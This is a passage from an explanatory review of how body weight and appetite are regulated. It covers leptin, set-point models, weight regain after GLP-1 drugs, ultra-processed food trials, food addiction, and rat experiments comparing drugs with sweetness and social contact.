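Energy balance is hard to measure in people, which limits how much any of these studies can prove. Müller and colleagues describe a closely controlled experiment in which researchers calculated the balance both from food intake and energy use and from changes in body tissue. The two results differed by about 800 to 1,000 kcal a day, far more than most of the effects in dispute.

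### Leptin as a warning of low fat

A few people are born without working leptin. They eat enormous amounts and become severely obese, and leptin treatment reverses this. But most people with obesity already have high leptin, because they have a lot of fat. Giving them more leptin led to either no weight loss or a moderate and highly variable amount, even in a trial that raised their leptin to 19 times the placebo group's level.

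Supporters of the set-point model attribute this to leptin resistance, a weakened response to the hormone. Purnell and Le Roux propose that the brain reacts as if the body had too little fat, like a thermostat whose sensor reads too low. In their account, fat accumulates until there is enough leptin to restore the normal signal, and the brain then defends that higher level of fat. Speakman and his collaborators regard leptin resistance as an assumption added to rescue the set-point model, which obesity would otherwise contradict.

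The treatment trial is hard to reconcile with the simplest kind of leptin resistance, in which the brain registers a fixed fraction of the leptin in the blood. If that fraction were half, doubling blood leptin by injection would restore the signal, and the 19-fold rise in the trial should have caused drastic weight loss. Either the signal stops increasing above a certain leptin level, or little of the extra leptin reached the brain. A sensor that responds only to low leptin levels could detect starvation but not limit obesity.

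Other evidence supports this reading. Giving people leptin after they have lost weight partly reverses the fall in their energy use. Jansson, Anesten and colleagues (2023) found in *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation* that leptin reduced weight in lean mice but not in obese ones. Leptin still matters in moderate obesity, though, because animals and people without any become far heavier than that.

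Something other than leptin must help to resist weight gain. When overfeeding stops, animals' leptin returns to normal within a couple of days, but they continue to eat little. Lund and colleagues also describe an experiment on mice that could not make leptin. The mice ate 78 per cent less after researchers gave them fluid that had held fat tissue from overfed rats. The amount of leptin in the fluid had no effect on its own, and it took 20 times as much to match the fluid's effect. Nobody has identified the other substance.

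Jansson and colleagues suggest that the body also senses its weight through cells in the leg bones. When they implanted heavy capsules in mice, the animals lost tissue until their total weight, including the capsule, was close to normal. The effect was stronger in obese mice than in lean ones, whereas leptin has a weaker effect in obese mice. However, carrying a capsule may be stressful, and stress alone could reduce weight.

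### Why defence against loss is stronger

The overfeeding experiments show that people resist weight gain, at least when it is rapid. But many people gain weight slowly for decades, while few lose it slowly without meaning to. *Fatness and fitness* (Higginson, McNamara and Houston, 2016) offers an evolutionary explanation for this difference. It models an animal that must choose between resting in safety and foraging where predators might catch it. Fat protects the animal from starvation but makes it easier to catch.

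In the simulation, the animal has a 40 per cent chance of finding food each time it forages. The chance of finding none is about 8 per cent over five periods, 0.6 per cent over ten and 0.004 per cent over twenty. The first reserves of fat therefore protect against common shortages, and later reserves against extremely rare ones. The risk from predators rises only gradually with weight, and the fattest animal is three times as likely to be killed as one with no reserves. Being too thin is much more dangerous than being too fat by the same amount, so natural selection for a mechanism that limits fat is weak. Higginson and colleagues suggest that the immediate reward of food could easily override such a mechanism.

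Speakman proposes instead that predators kept the upper limit low until human ancestors learned to use fire and weapons and to defend themselves in groups. In his account, mutations that raised the limit then did little harm, so it drifted upwards by different amounts in different families. This would explain why some people stay lean when food is plentiful while others become obese. But in the simulation by Higginson and colleagues, a lower risk from predators raised both limits together, so everyone would become somewhat fatter and the gap between the limits would stay about the same. This undermines Speakman's history of the limits, though people could still have two of them.

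### A test from GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite, and tirzepatide imitates both GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. People in trials of these drugs have typically lost 15 to 20 per cent of their weight. About half of users stop within a year, so there is now a good deal of evidence about what happens after people stop.

West, Scragg and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, combined 37 studies of weight-loss drugs of all kinds, with 9,341 participants. Those on semaglutide or tirzepatide lost an average of 14.7 kg. After stopping, they regained about 0.8 kg a month, or 9.9 kg in the first year. Budini, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, analysed six trials with 3,236 participants and found that, within a year of stopping, people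 regained 60 per cent of the weight they had lost.

Later reviews also found substantial weight regain. *Weight Regain After Discontinuation of GLP-1 and GIP/GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports that people gained 6.9 per cent in the 48 weeks after switching from semaglutide to a placebo, and 14.0 per cent in the 52 weeks after switching from tirzepatide. *Weight regain following discontinuation of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in adults*, which covers 8,993 patients, found an average gain of 9.1 per cent after stopping and a difference of 17.9 per cent from people who continued treatment.

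The reviews disagree about how much weight people regain beyond the first year after treatment. West and colleagues assumed a constant rate of regain and projected that people would reach their old weight about a year and a half after stopping semaglutide or tirzepatide. Budini and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off when people have regained 75 per cent of the weight they lost. Both are extrapolations, because the large trials followed people for no more than a year after treatment.

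### Do the drugs lower the defended level?

Purnell and Le Roux argue that effective drugs lower the set point, but only while people take them. Hall's simulations suggest that semaglutide lowers intake by up to 1,300 kcal a day and cuts the feedback from 95 to 49 kcal a day for each kilogram lost. Together, these effects produce a weight loss of about 17.6 kg, compared with about 10.8 kg if the feedback had stayed at full strength. Hall's figures for tirzepatide are similar, with feedback of 48 kcal a day per kilogram.

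This doesn't show whether the drug moved a set point. In Hall's equation, lowering intake by P has the same effect on eating as lowering the set point by P/k kilograms. Keramati and Gutkin found the same problem with tasty food, which changes behaviour just as a higher set point would.

Energy use may help show whether GLP-1 drugs lower the body's target for fat or only suppress appetite. If they lowered the target for the whole system, the body would not need to save energy after weight loss. *Beyond GLP-1 Agonists* reports an analysis of ten trials with 282 participants, which found that the drugs had no overall effect on energy expenditure. It concludes that the usual metabolic slowdown after weight loss still occurs during treatment. That suggests the drugs suppress appetite while another part of the system still responds to the lost fat. But the trials tested exenatide and liraglutide,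 two older and weaker drugs, and the body might control appetite and energy use through separate loops with separate targets.

The regain after treatment rules out a complete and lasting reset, but its speed gives little support to the common view that the body defends its old weight. With a k of 95, people should regain nearly all the lost weight within a year. With a passive body, they would regain about 70 per cent, because they would go back to eating as before while their smaller body burned less. The reviews' figures for the first year are 60 and 67 per cent. Regain may be slower than a k of 95 predicts because people are resisting a strong appetite, and the drugs take weeks to leave the body. Or, as the dual-intervention model would suggest, many of these people are still between their limits, where nothing pushes their weight back up quickly.

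West and colleagues found that people regained weight about 0.3 kg a month faster after stopping weight-loss drugs than after ending diet and exercise programmes, even when they had lost the same amount. A set point should drive regain equally in both cases. The researchers suggest that the programmes teach habits people keep, whereas drugs make such habits less necessary. However, they compared separate sets of trials, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap.

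If a quarter of the loss does last, the drugs may have lowered the level at which weight settles, as *Weight Reduction with GLP-1 Agonists and Paths for Discontinuation* suggests. A small change in habits could do the same. In a passive body, eating 100 kcal a day less than before treatment is enough to keep 4 kg off, about a quarter of the average loss on these drugs.

### What all three models can still explain

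All three models broadly fit regain after dieting, weight loss after overfeeding and a stable adult weight. They also broadly fit the rise in obesity from 4.6 per cent of the world's adults in 1980 to 14.0 per cent in 2019. The settling-point model explains the rise most simply, because richer food should raise the level at which weight settles. The dual-intervention model also predicts that people with high upper limits should gain most. The set-point model can explain the rise only with leptin resistance or a set point that changes.

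Speakman and colleagues object that people also gain weight when they start college or get married, and that a target that moves with such events is hardly a set point. This objection is too strong, because the body's other targets can move too, as the target for temperature does in fever. But the set-point model still needs an account of what moves the target, or it can be used to explain any change in weight after it happens.

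The Pima people of Mexico and the United States show how genes and surroundings can combine. Their body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ranged from about 16 to 36 in a remote part of Mexico and from about 16 to 70 in the United States. The leanest people were equally lean in both places, which suggests that rich food affects some people far more than others. Either high upper limits on body fat or weak feedback around a single set point would produce this pattern.

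Researchers have not found the set point itself. In 1977 David Wirtshafter and John Davis argued that only finding a set point in the brain would justify assuming that one exists, and *Ingestive Classics*, a series by the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, observed forty years later that it was still missing. The regulated variable may also be something other than fat, such as lean tissue, the carbohydrate stored in muscle and liver, or the rate at which the body uses energy.

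Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose putting very lean people and people with obesity through the same period of underfeeding. The set-point model predicts that appetite and energy use would respond about equally strongly in both groups. The dual-intervention model predicts a much stronger response in the lean group, because only they would fall below their lower limit.

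## How does palatable food lead to eating beyond need?

Most people finish a meal within half an hour, but the body takes hours to absorb it. If the brain waited for the nutrients to arrive, people would eat far too much, so it relies on faster signals. Taste, smell and texture provide the first information about the food. Nerves in the stomach wall respond as it stretches, and the gut releases hormones such as cholecystokinin and GLP-1 when food reaches the intestine. Whether or not the body defends a set point for fat over months, these signals largely determine how much someone eats in one meal.

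The cues the body uses to regulate eating do not measure energy directly. Stomach stretch depends on volume, so a bowl of soup can fill the stomach as much as a bowl of ice cream with several times the energy. Sweetness usually indicates sugar, but saccharin is sweet and supplies no energy. Drinks reduce hunger less than their energy content would suggest. Soft food spends little time in the mouth, so a lot of it can reach the stomach before gut hormones rise. Cooks and manufacturers can therefore change these cues and the energy content of food independently.

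### How a wrong estimate changes when an animal stops

Keramati and Gutkin base the reward for eating on such an estimate, made from taste and smell. If K̂ is the energy the food seems to contain, then

r = D(h) − D(h + K̂)

However, the animal's internal state changes by K, the energy the food really contains. Because the reward depends only on K̂, food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it meets the animal's need just as well.

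If drive is the squared distance from the set point, an animal that slowly burns energy eats a portion once its deficit exceeds half of what the portion seems to contain. It therefore eats a portion that tastes like 2 units when it is 1 unit below its set point. It ends up 1 above if the portion actually contains 2 units, but 3 above if it contains 4. Saccharin contains no energy, so eating it never shrinks the deficit and the animal always has a reason to take more.

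In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a bonus for pleasantness, T, causes overeating without any such error. With a bonus of 4, the animal eats as soon as its internal state falls to the set point, instead of waiting for a deficit.

| Food | Seems to contain | Contains | Bonus | Level before eating | Level after eating | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 below | 1 above | At the set point |
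| Richer than it tastes | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 below | 3 above | 1 above |
| Very palatable | 2 | 2 | 4 | At the set point | 2 above | 1 above |

In the simulation, an agent started 50 units below its set point. With plain food, it climbed to the set point and stayed there. With palatable food of the same energy content, it ate more and settled above the set point. When it could choose between the two, it preferred the palatable food and again settled too high. The excess was limited because the further the agent rose above its set point, the more each extra portion increased its drive, until the increase cancelled the palatability bonus.

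The shift is T/(2K), so the same bonus causes a larger overshoot when each portion contains less energy. If pleasantness were the only problem, energy-dense food should do less harm than light food, unless it also brought a larger bonus. A biased estimate has the opposite effect, because the overshoot grows with the energy that the taste doesn't indicate.

Animals can correct some of these errors. Mice that cannot taste sweetness still learn to prefer sugar water to plain water, so the brain must also learn a food's value from signals that arise after swallowing. An error would last only if the food's taste remained a poor guide to its contents, or if the meal ended before the later signals could influence it.

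### Trials of ultra-processed food

Researchers have mostly tested how much people eat by comparing ultra-processed food with simpler food. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made from food extracts and additives. The category comes from the Nova classification and includes sweets, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals.

In the best-known trial, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), ten men and ten women lived in a research hospital for four weeks. Each person ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. Staff served about twice as much food as each person needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. As served, the two diets contained similar amounts of energy, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed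 diet, gaining 0.9 kg on it and losing 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

The order of the diets did not significantly affect intake. People who had overeaten for two weeks ate less as soon as the food changed, which they would not have done if the first diet had raised a set point. The effect also seems to depend on the menu or the setting. Participants ate about the same amount on both diets during the one day a week they spent in a sealed room that measured their energy use, where each diet had a fixed menu. Some of the weight they gained may have been water, because they ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

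Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, argue that the effect was probably temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and they calculate that the difference would have nearly vanished after two more weeks. But intake on the unprocessed diet was also falling, by about 8 kcal a day. If both trends had continued, the gap would have taken about three weeks to close, and there is no obvious reason to expect appetite to change at a constant rate. In the second week of each diet, the gap was still 459 kcal a day.

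The other short trials are harder to interpret. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* describes a Japanese trial in which nine men ate 813.5 kcal a day more during a week of ultra-processed food, but the comparison diet contained much more fibre. Rutigliani and colleagues also cite a three-week trial by Preston and colleagues, which found no significant difference in energy intake among 43 young men. But it assigned the men to either adequate or excess calories, so the result is not a reliable measure of how much they would choose to eat.

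Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, ran a longer trial outside hospital. The participants were 55 staff of a London hospital, nearly all women. They were overweight or obese and already got about two-thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. They spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break between. The researchers delivered all the food for both diets free, and people could eat as much as they liked. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide.

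Participants lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always cause overeating, although these results don't show what would happen to someone who normally ate little of it. Ten people dropped out during the minimally processed diet and none during the other. Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, so they may have lost some of the extra weight because they liked the food less. Those who ate that diet second followed it less closely and lost less weight than those who ate it first.

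### Energy density, speed, pleasure or protein?

Hall and colleagues matched the energy density of the two diets' meals by dissolving fibre in the drinks of the ultra-processed diet. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals contained about 85 per cent more energy per gram than the meals of the other diet. If people stopped eating when their stomachs were full, they should have eaten about the same weight of food on both diets.

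*Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 1,680 meals, excluding drinks and snacks, from a trial comparing unprocessed and ultra-processed diets. Every participant ate a greater weight of food on the unprocessed diet, 57 per cent more on average. If they had eaten equal weights on both diets, the ultra-processed meals would have supplied about 80 per cent more energy. They supplied 15 per cent more, or about 330 kcal a day, so people had compensated for most but not all of the difference in energy density. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, another reanalysis of the same meals, also reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich food.

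Brunstrom and colleagues suggest instead that people ate large unprocessed meals partly because they were seeking vitamins and minerals, which they could get only by eating bulky food. About half the weight of these meals came from foods with less than 1 kcal per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables, even though people could have taken more of the richer dishes. But the trial did not vary vitamins separately, and people may have eaten 99 per cent of the blueberries simply because they liked them.

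Eating speed could matter because it determines how much food arrives before the slower signals that end a meal. In Hall's trial, people consumed 17 kcal more per minute on the ultra-processed diet. If those signals lagged ten minutes behind the food, this would add 170 kcal to each meal, or about 510 kcal over three meals a day. The ten-minute lag is an assumption, but a delay that short could produce an error of the observed size.

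*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* argued in 2020 that energy density and eating rate affect how much energy people take in from processed foods. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested eating rate directly. In the trial, 41 Dutch adults ate two almost entirely ultra-processed diets for two weeks each. One diet consisted of foods with textures that people eat slowly, and the other of foods they eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, and participants liked them equally. Participants ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference did not shrink over the two weeks. They felt about as hungry before meals and as full afterwards on both diets.

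This is good evidence that texture matters, but it has two weaknesses. Eating 369 kcal a day less for two weeks should produce a weight difference of about 0.7 kg. Body weight did not differ between the diets, although fat mass fell by 0.43 kg on the slow one. The slow diet also offered more protein, 21 per cent of energy against 16. Forde and colleagues conclude that the diets' nutrients did not explain the effect, but participants ate similar amounts of protein on both diets, 110 and 103 grams a day, as they would have if they had eaten until they had enough protein.

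Hall and colleagues considered the same explanation, called protein leverage. Protein supplied 15.6 per cent of the energy in their unprocessed diet and 14 per cent in the ultra-processed one. Someone who got enough protein from 2,500 kcal of the unprocessed diet would need about 2,790 kcal of the ultra-processed diet to get the same amount. The extra 290 kcal is a little over half of the observed difference, and Hall and colleagues estimate that protein could explain at most about half. Protein intake was almost identical on the two diets, as the explanation requires. But the participants could have chosen the dishes with more protein, and it is unclear why they ate extra fat and carbohydrate instead.

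The evidence that people overeat because food is more pleasant is weaker than commonly assumed. Hall's participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, as did Forde's. Some researchers instead call a food hyperpalatable if it combines fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt above certain levels. Brunstrom and colleagues found that people ate more energy at meals in which fat and carbohydrate supplied roughly equal shares. They argue that such mixtures are more rewarding than either nutrient alone. Pleasantness ratings can't rule out this effect, because people can want a food more without liking it more.

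Hall designed a second trial to separate these causes, with one minimally processed diet and three ultra-processed diets that varied in energy density and hyperpalatability. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presents interim results for 18 of 36 planned participants. Daily intake differed between diets by about 170 to 1,000 kcal, but pleasantness ratings and eating rates did not differ significantly. Eating speed and conscious liking therefore can't easily explain the largest differences, so energy density is a strong candidate. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists the trial as complete in August 2025, with 66 participants.

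### Rats that ate cheesecake

The human trials lasted weeks and mostly measured meals. Paul Johnson and Paul Kenny asked whether longer exposure to rich food changes the reward system, as drugs appear to. In *Dopamine D2 receptors in addiction-like reward dysfunction and compulsive eating in obese rats* (2010), they gave one group of rats almost unlimited access to bacon, sausage, cheesecake, frosting and chocolate for 40 days. A second group had the same food for one hour a day, and a third had only standard chow. The rats with almost unlimited access became obese.

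Johnson and Kenny used implanted electrodes to measure the rats' reward thresholds, which rose steadily in the group with almost unlimited access to the rich food but not in the other groups. The thresholds were still raised two weeks after the researchers took the food away, longer than the week or so reported after drug use stops.

They then taught rats that a light signalled an electric shock to the feet. When the light came on, rats from the other groups ate much less of the rich food, but the obese rats kept eating. The obese rats also had fewer dopamine D2 receptors in the striatum. When the researchers used a virus to reduce these receptors in other rats, thresholds rose within days of the rats getting extended access to rich food. The low receptor count is therefore less likely to have been only a by-product of obesity.

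These results resemble those of the cocaine escalation experiments, but the reward threshold may mean something different in an obese animal. In 2000 Stephanie Fulton and colleagues showed that food restriction makes brain stimulation more rewarding at some electrode sites, and that leptin reverses this. Part of the rise in threshold in Johnson and Kenny's rats could therefore have been a normal response to large fat stores. The shock test is as ambiguous as it was with cocaine, and the obese rats may also have been worse at learning that the light signaled a shock.

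### What brain scans show in people

In 2001 Gene-Jack Wang and colleagues reported that ten people with severe obesity had fewer available D2 receptors than ten people without it. This matched the later findings in rats, but results from other human studies have been inconsistent. The 2001 study also can't show whether the obesity or the low receptor availability came first.

Valerie Darcey and colleagues (2025), in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*, looked for the dopamine release that an addictive food might cause. They scanned 50 adults of widely varying weight before and after a milkshake high in fat and sugar, using a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for D2 receptors. A surge of dopamine should therefore leave less tracer bound. On average, the milkshake caused no significant change in tracer binding. Individual responses varied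 widely but were not related to body fat.

This method can detect the dopamine response to many addictive drugs, so the response to a milkshake is probably much smaller. But the scans average over many minutes and could miss short bursts at the first taste, which theories of learning and wanting rely on. The result is evidence against the claim that rich food floods the brain with dopamine as cocaine does, though it doesn't rule out smaller effects.

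Food may also affect the brain through hormones. *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a trial of two meals matched on a dozen nutritional measures. The ultra-processed meal raised insulin more and delayed the body's switch to burning carbohydrate, and these differences correlated with people's brain responses to pictures of food. Insulin normally reduces both eating and the activity of dopamine neurons, so the larger surge doesn't by itself explain why people would eat more.

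### Is food addiction a proper diagnosis?

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, lists food addiction. Researchers who think it should be listed usually rely on the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that adapts the criteria for drug dependence to food. It asks about eating more than intended, failed attempts to cut down, withdrawal and continued eating despite harm. Ashley Gearhardt, who led its development, and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued in 2022 that highly processed foods meet the standards once used to judge tobacco addictive, because people eat them compulsively, crave them, find them strongly reinforcing and eat them partly to change their mood. On this view, foods can be addictive without intoxicating people, just as cigarettes can.

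Critics reply that nobody has identified an addictive substance in food equivalent to nicotine. People who score highly on the scale tend to overeat many foods, and many of them also meet the criteria for binge eating disorder, an existing diagnosis. Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed in 2014 that "eating addiction" would be a better name, because the problem lies in the behaviour rather than a particular ingredient. Everyone also has to eat, so it is harder to separate normal use from abuse than it is with drugs.

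De Ridder, Manning and colleagues (2016), in *Allostasis in health and food addiction*, tried to link food addiction to a moving set point. They recorded electrical brain activity in 20 lean people and 46 people with obesity, and divided the obese group by Yale scale score. They conclude that in food addiction, food takes on abnormal importance, which resets a reference level and so leads to withdrawal. However, they measured "allostasis" by asking whether people needed more of something to get the same effect, and averaged the answers over twelve domains that included alcohol, music, shopping and love. A rising set point should produce tolerance first, but high scorers on the Yale scale reported no more tolerance than the other groups, although they did report more withdrawal from food.

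The diagnosis would be most useful if it identified people with binge eating disorder whose eating took a different course from that of others with the disorder, or who needed different treatment. The distress that high scorers report is real, whatever doctors call it. But the evidence that a particular food causes a drug-like change in the human brain is still weak and comes mostly from rats.

### Which kind of failure is it?

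The diet trials best fit the explanation that the body misreads how much energy it has taken in. In Hall's and Forde's experiments, people ate hundreds of kilocalories more on one diet than on the other, yet felt no fuller. If pleasure had led them to eat past fullness, they should have reported feeling fuller. If their set point had risen, Hall's participants should have kept overeating when they switched to unprocessed food. The reading was only partly wrong, since people compensated for most of the difference in energy density.

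When someone who feels full orders dessert, a competing motive explains it better than a shifted baseline does. The same may be true of the rats that kept eating despite a danger signal. The rats' raised thresholds are the main evidence that rich food can also shift a baseline, but there is no comparable measurement in people.

Weight gain can level off even if an error recurs at every meal. By Hall's equation, a lasting increase of 500 kcal a day in the drive to eat would add about 4 kg with his usual estimate of the feedback on appetite, and 20 kg without that feedback. Food that distorts the fast signals can therefore explain a moderate gain on its own, but severe obesity would also require the slower control of body fat to be weak or to have a high target.

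## Why are most people who meet drugs and rich food not captured?

Most people who try an addictive drug never become dependent on it. James Anthony and colleagues used a US survey from 1990–92 to calculate what share of people who had ever used a drug had been dependent on it. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues later used a larger survey from the early 2000s to estimate what share of users would become dependent in their lifetime.

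| Drug | Dependent at some point, 1990–92 survey | Estimated lifetime risk, later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | No estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The two figures for tobacco differ partly because the later survey left out people who had smoked only a few cigarettes. Estimates for cannabis vary too. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use* cites research from Australia, New Zealand and the United States in which one in six or seven users became dependent. Household surveys miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead, so they probably understate the risk from heroin more than the risk from other drugs.

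Dependence often ends, too. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that half of the people who become dependent on cocaine recover within about five years, and half of those dependent on alcohol within about fourteen.

### Rats with the same access to cocaine

People choose how much of a drug to take, so surveys can't separate vulnerability from exposure. Animal experiments can at least give every animal the same opportunity to take it. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats inject themselves with cocaine for about three months, then scored them on three criteria: whether they kept seeking cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard they would work for one dose, and whether they continued when the drug came with a shock. A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third. Seventeen per cent of the rats met all three and 41 per cent met none.

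Seventeen per cent of the rats met all three criteria, which is close to the share of human cocaine users who become addicted. But the scoring method partly determines this figure, since no more than a third of the rats could have met all three. The tendency of the same rats to score high on every criterion is more informative. If the criteria were unrelated, only about 4 per cent of the rats would have met all three.

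Later studies are less consistent. In *[18F]-Fluorodeoxyglucose-Positron Emission Tomography in Rats with Prolonged Cocaine Self-Administration*, 8 of 43 rats met all three criteria and 15 met none, whereas chance would give about 3 and 9. *Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer Responses Do Not Correlate With Addiction-Like Behavior* reports that 7 of 36 rats met all three and 11 met none. But in *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior*, 5 of 45 rats met all three and 8 met none, which is about what chance would give based on how often these rats met each criterion.

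In the brain-imaging study, the rats that met all three criteria had taken no more cocaine in total than those that met none, so greater exposure doesn't explain the difference. Breeding explains some of the difference, at least for alcohol. *Sub-dimensions of Alcohol Use Disorder in Alcohol Preferring and Non-preferring Rats* applied similar criteria to 32 rats from a line bred to prefer alcohol and 31 ordinary rats. Six of the rats bred to prefer alcohol met all three criteria and nine met none, while two of the ordinary rats met all three.

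### Who gains weight on the same food?

Rich food also affects some individuals much more than others. When Barry Levin fed a moderately rich diet to rats of an ordinary laboratory strain, about half became obese and the rest stayed close to the weight of rats on standard chow. He bred the two types into separate lines within a few generations, which showed that much of the difference was inherited.

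The same seems to be true of people. In the experiment that overfed identical twins, individual gains ranged from about 4 to 13 kg, but the two twins in each pair tended to gain similar amounts. In 1986 Albert Stunkard and colleagues studied 540 Danish adults adopted as children. The adoptees' weight was related to that of their biological parents but not to that of their adoptive parents.

Small differences in regulation could produce large differences in weight. By Hall's equation, richer food that adds 2 kg to someone whose appetite feedback matches his usual estimate would add 6 kg to someone whose feedback is only 15 kcal a day per kilogram. However, the twin and adoption studies don't show whether people inherit weaker feedback, a higher target or a stronger liking for food. They also can't explain why obesity has become so much more common since 1980, because human genes have hardly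 changed since then.

### Saccharin or cocaine?

Most drug experiments give the animal nothing to do except take the drug. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* notes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs when they have other options. In the best-known example, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (Lenoir, Serre and colleagues, 2007), rats chose eight times a day between an injection of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. The rats were neither hungry nor thirsty, and they sampled both rewards each day before choosing. Ninety-four per cent of them preferred saccharin.

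The rats still preferred saccharin when the experimenters raised the cocaine dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, and when the sweet water arrived 18 seconds late. Cocaine was still a reward, since rats chose it over plain water. Eleven other rats were first allowed to take cocaine for six hours a day for 18 days, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 mg. After ten days of choosing between cocaine and saccharin, none of them preferred cocaine.

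Several theories of addiction have difficulty explaining this result. In Redish's model, the learned value of a drug keeps growing until it exceeds that of any natural reward. In the earlier example from the 2017 set-point model, doubling the set point raised the value of a dose of cocaine from 3,600 to 7,600. If saccharin had a fixed value of 5,000, rats should have switched to cocaine once their intake of it had escalated.

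The set-point model can still hold if saccharin relieves the same deficit as cocaine. If a drink of saccharin raises the internal variable by 30 units and a dose of cocaine raises it by 20, the drink is worth 5,100 before escalation and 11,100 afterwards, more than cocaine both times. But the variable then can't simply be the amount of dopamine, because Lenoir and colleagues combined data from 18 papers and found that cocaine raises dopamine in the lower striatum far more than sweet drinks do.

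The rats' choice of saccharin does not show that their regulation worked either. Saccharin supplies no energy, so they had exchanged one misleading signal for another. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that intense sweetness is an unnaturally strong stimulus that can override homeostasis.

### When do rats choose the drug?

Rats that prefer sweet water to cocaine will switch to the drug if sweet water takes much more work to get. In an experiment described in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, cocaine always took two lever presses, and the experimenters raised the number required for sweet water, to as much as 16 times that, until the rats switched. When the same laboratory pooled five years of its experiments, fewer than 15 per cent of even the heaviest cocaine users kept choosing the drug, but this minority did so even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

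Many rats come to prefer heroin to saccharin after heavy use. In 2013 Lenoir and colleagues reported that the share with this preference rose from 11 per cent to 51 per cent with long access and heavy use. The preference persisted after acute withdrawal had passed, so the rats weren't choosing heroin only to relieve withdrawal. We would expect this if long use had increased their need for heroin, or its attraction, in a way that saccharin could not match.

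Monkeys often choose differently from rats. Lenoir and colleagues cite experiments in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while they lost a dangerous amount of weight. Some of these experiments made food ten times as hard to get as cocaine, but in one where the two were equally hard to get, every monkey still preferred the highest dose to a sugar pellet. How strong a reward appears also depends on the test. *Sugar addiction* concludes that rats offered one reward at a time seem less motivated by sugar than by cocaine or heroin.

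In a 2018 study, Eric Augier and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of rats kept choosing alcohol over a sweet drink. These rats made less of a protein that clears an inhibitory chemical messenger from the central amygdala. When the researchers reduced the protein in rats that had preferred the sweet drink, those rats began to choose alcohol. So a local change in the brain can make an animal vulnerable to alcohol without any change in its surroundings.

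### Company instead of drugs

Company, like sweetness, can compete with drugs. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door and spend a minute with another rat. When they had to choose, the rats almost always chose company, whatever the dose and however long they had gone without the drug, even if they scored high on addiction criteria. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a similar result with cocaine, which rats took only when contact with the other rat was long delayed or came with a punishment.

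Craving for methamphetamine normally grows during abstinence in rats that simply lose access to the drug, but it did not grow in Venniro's rats. This suggests that a companion did more than take up time the rats would otherwise have spent on drugs. If that were all it did, drug-seeking should have returned in full once the companion had gone. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, a 2026 study, traces the competition to dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Rats in that study would also work to reactivate the neurons that had responded to company.

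Whether company protects against drug use depends on the kind of company. *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* reports that isolation and defeat by other animals generally increase later drug use, while rewarding contact reduces it even in rats with long experience of drugs. *Friend of the Devil* reports that rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cage-mates had never had any.

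### Rat Park

The most famous experiment on how surroundings affect drug use is Rat Park, which the psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran in Canada in the late 1970s. They housed some rats alone in small wire cages and others together in a large enclosure with space to play, nest and mate. Both groups could drink plain water or a sweetened morphine solution. In one condition, the caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as the males in the enclosure.

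Bruce Petrie tried to repeat the result and reported in 1996 that housing made no such difference. Petrie suspected that the supplier's rats had changed genetically between the experiments. The original groups were also small, and because the rats drank the morphine, differences in their taste for sugar or bitterness could have affected the results.

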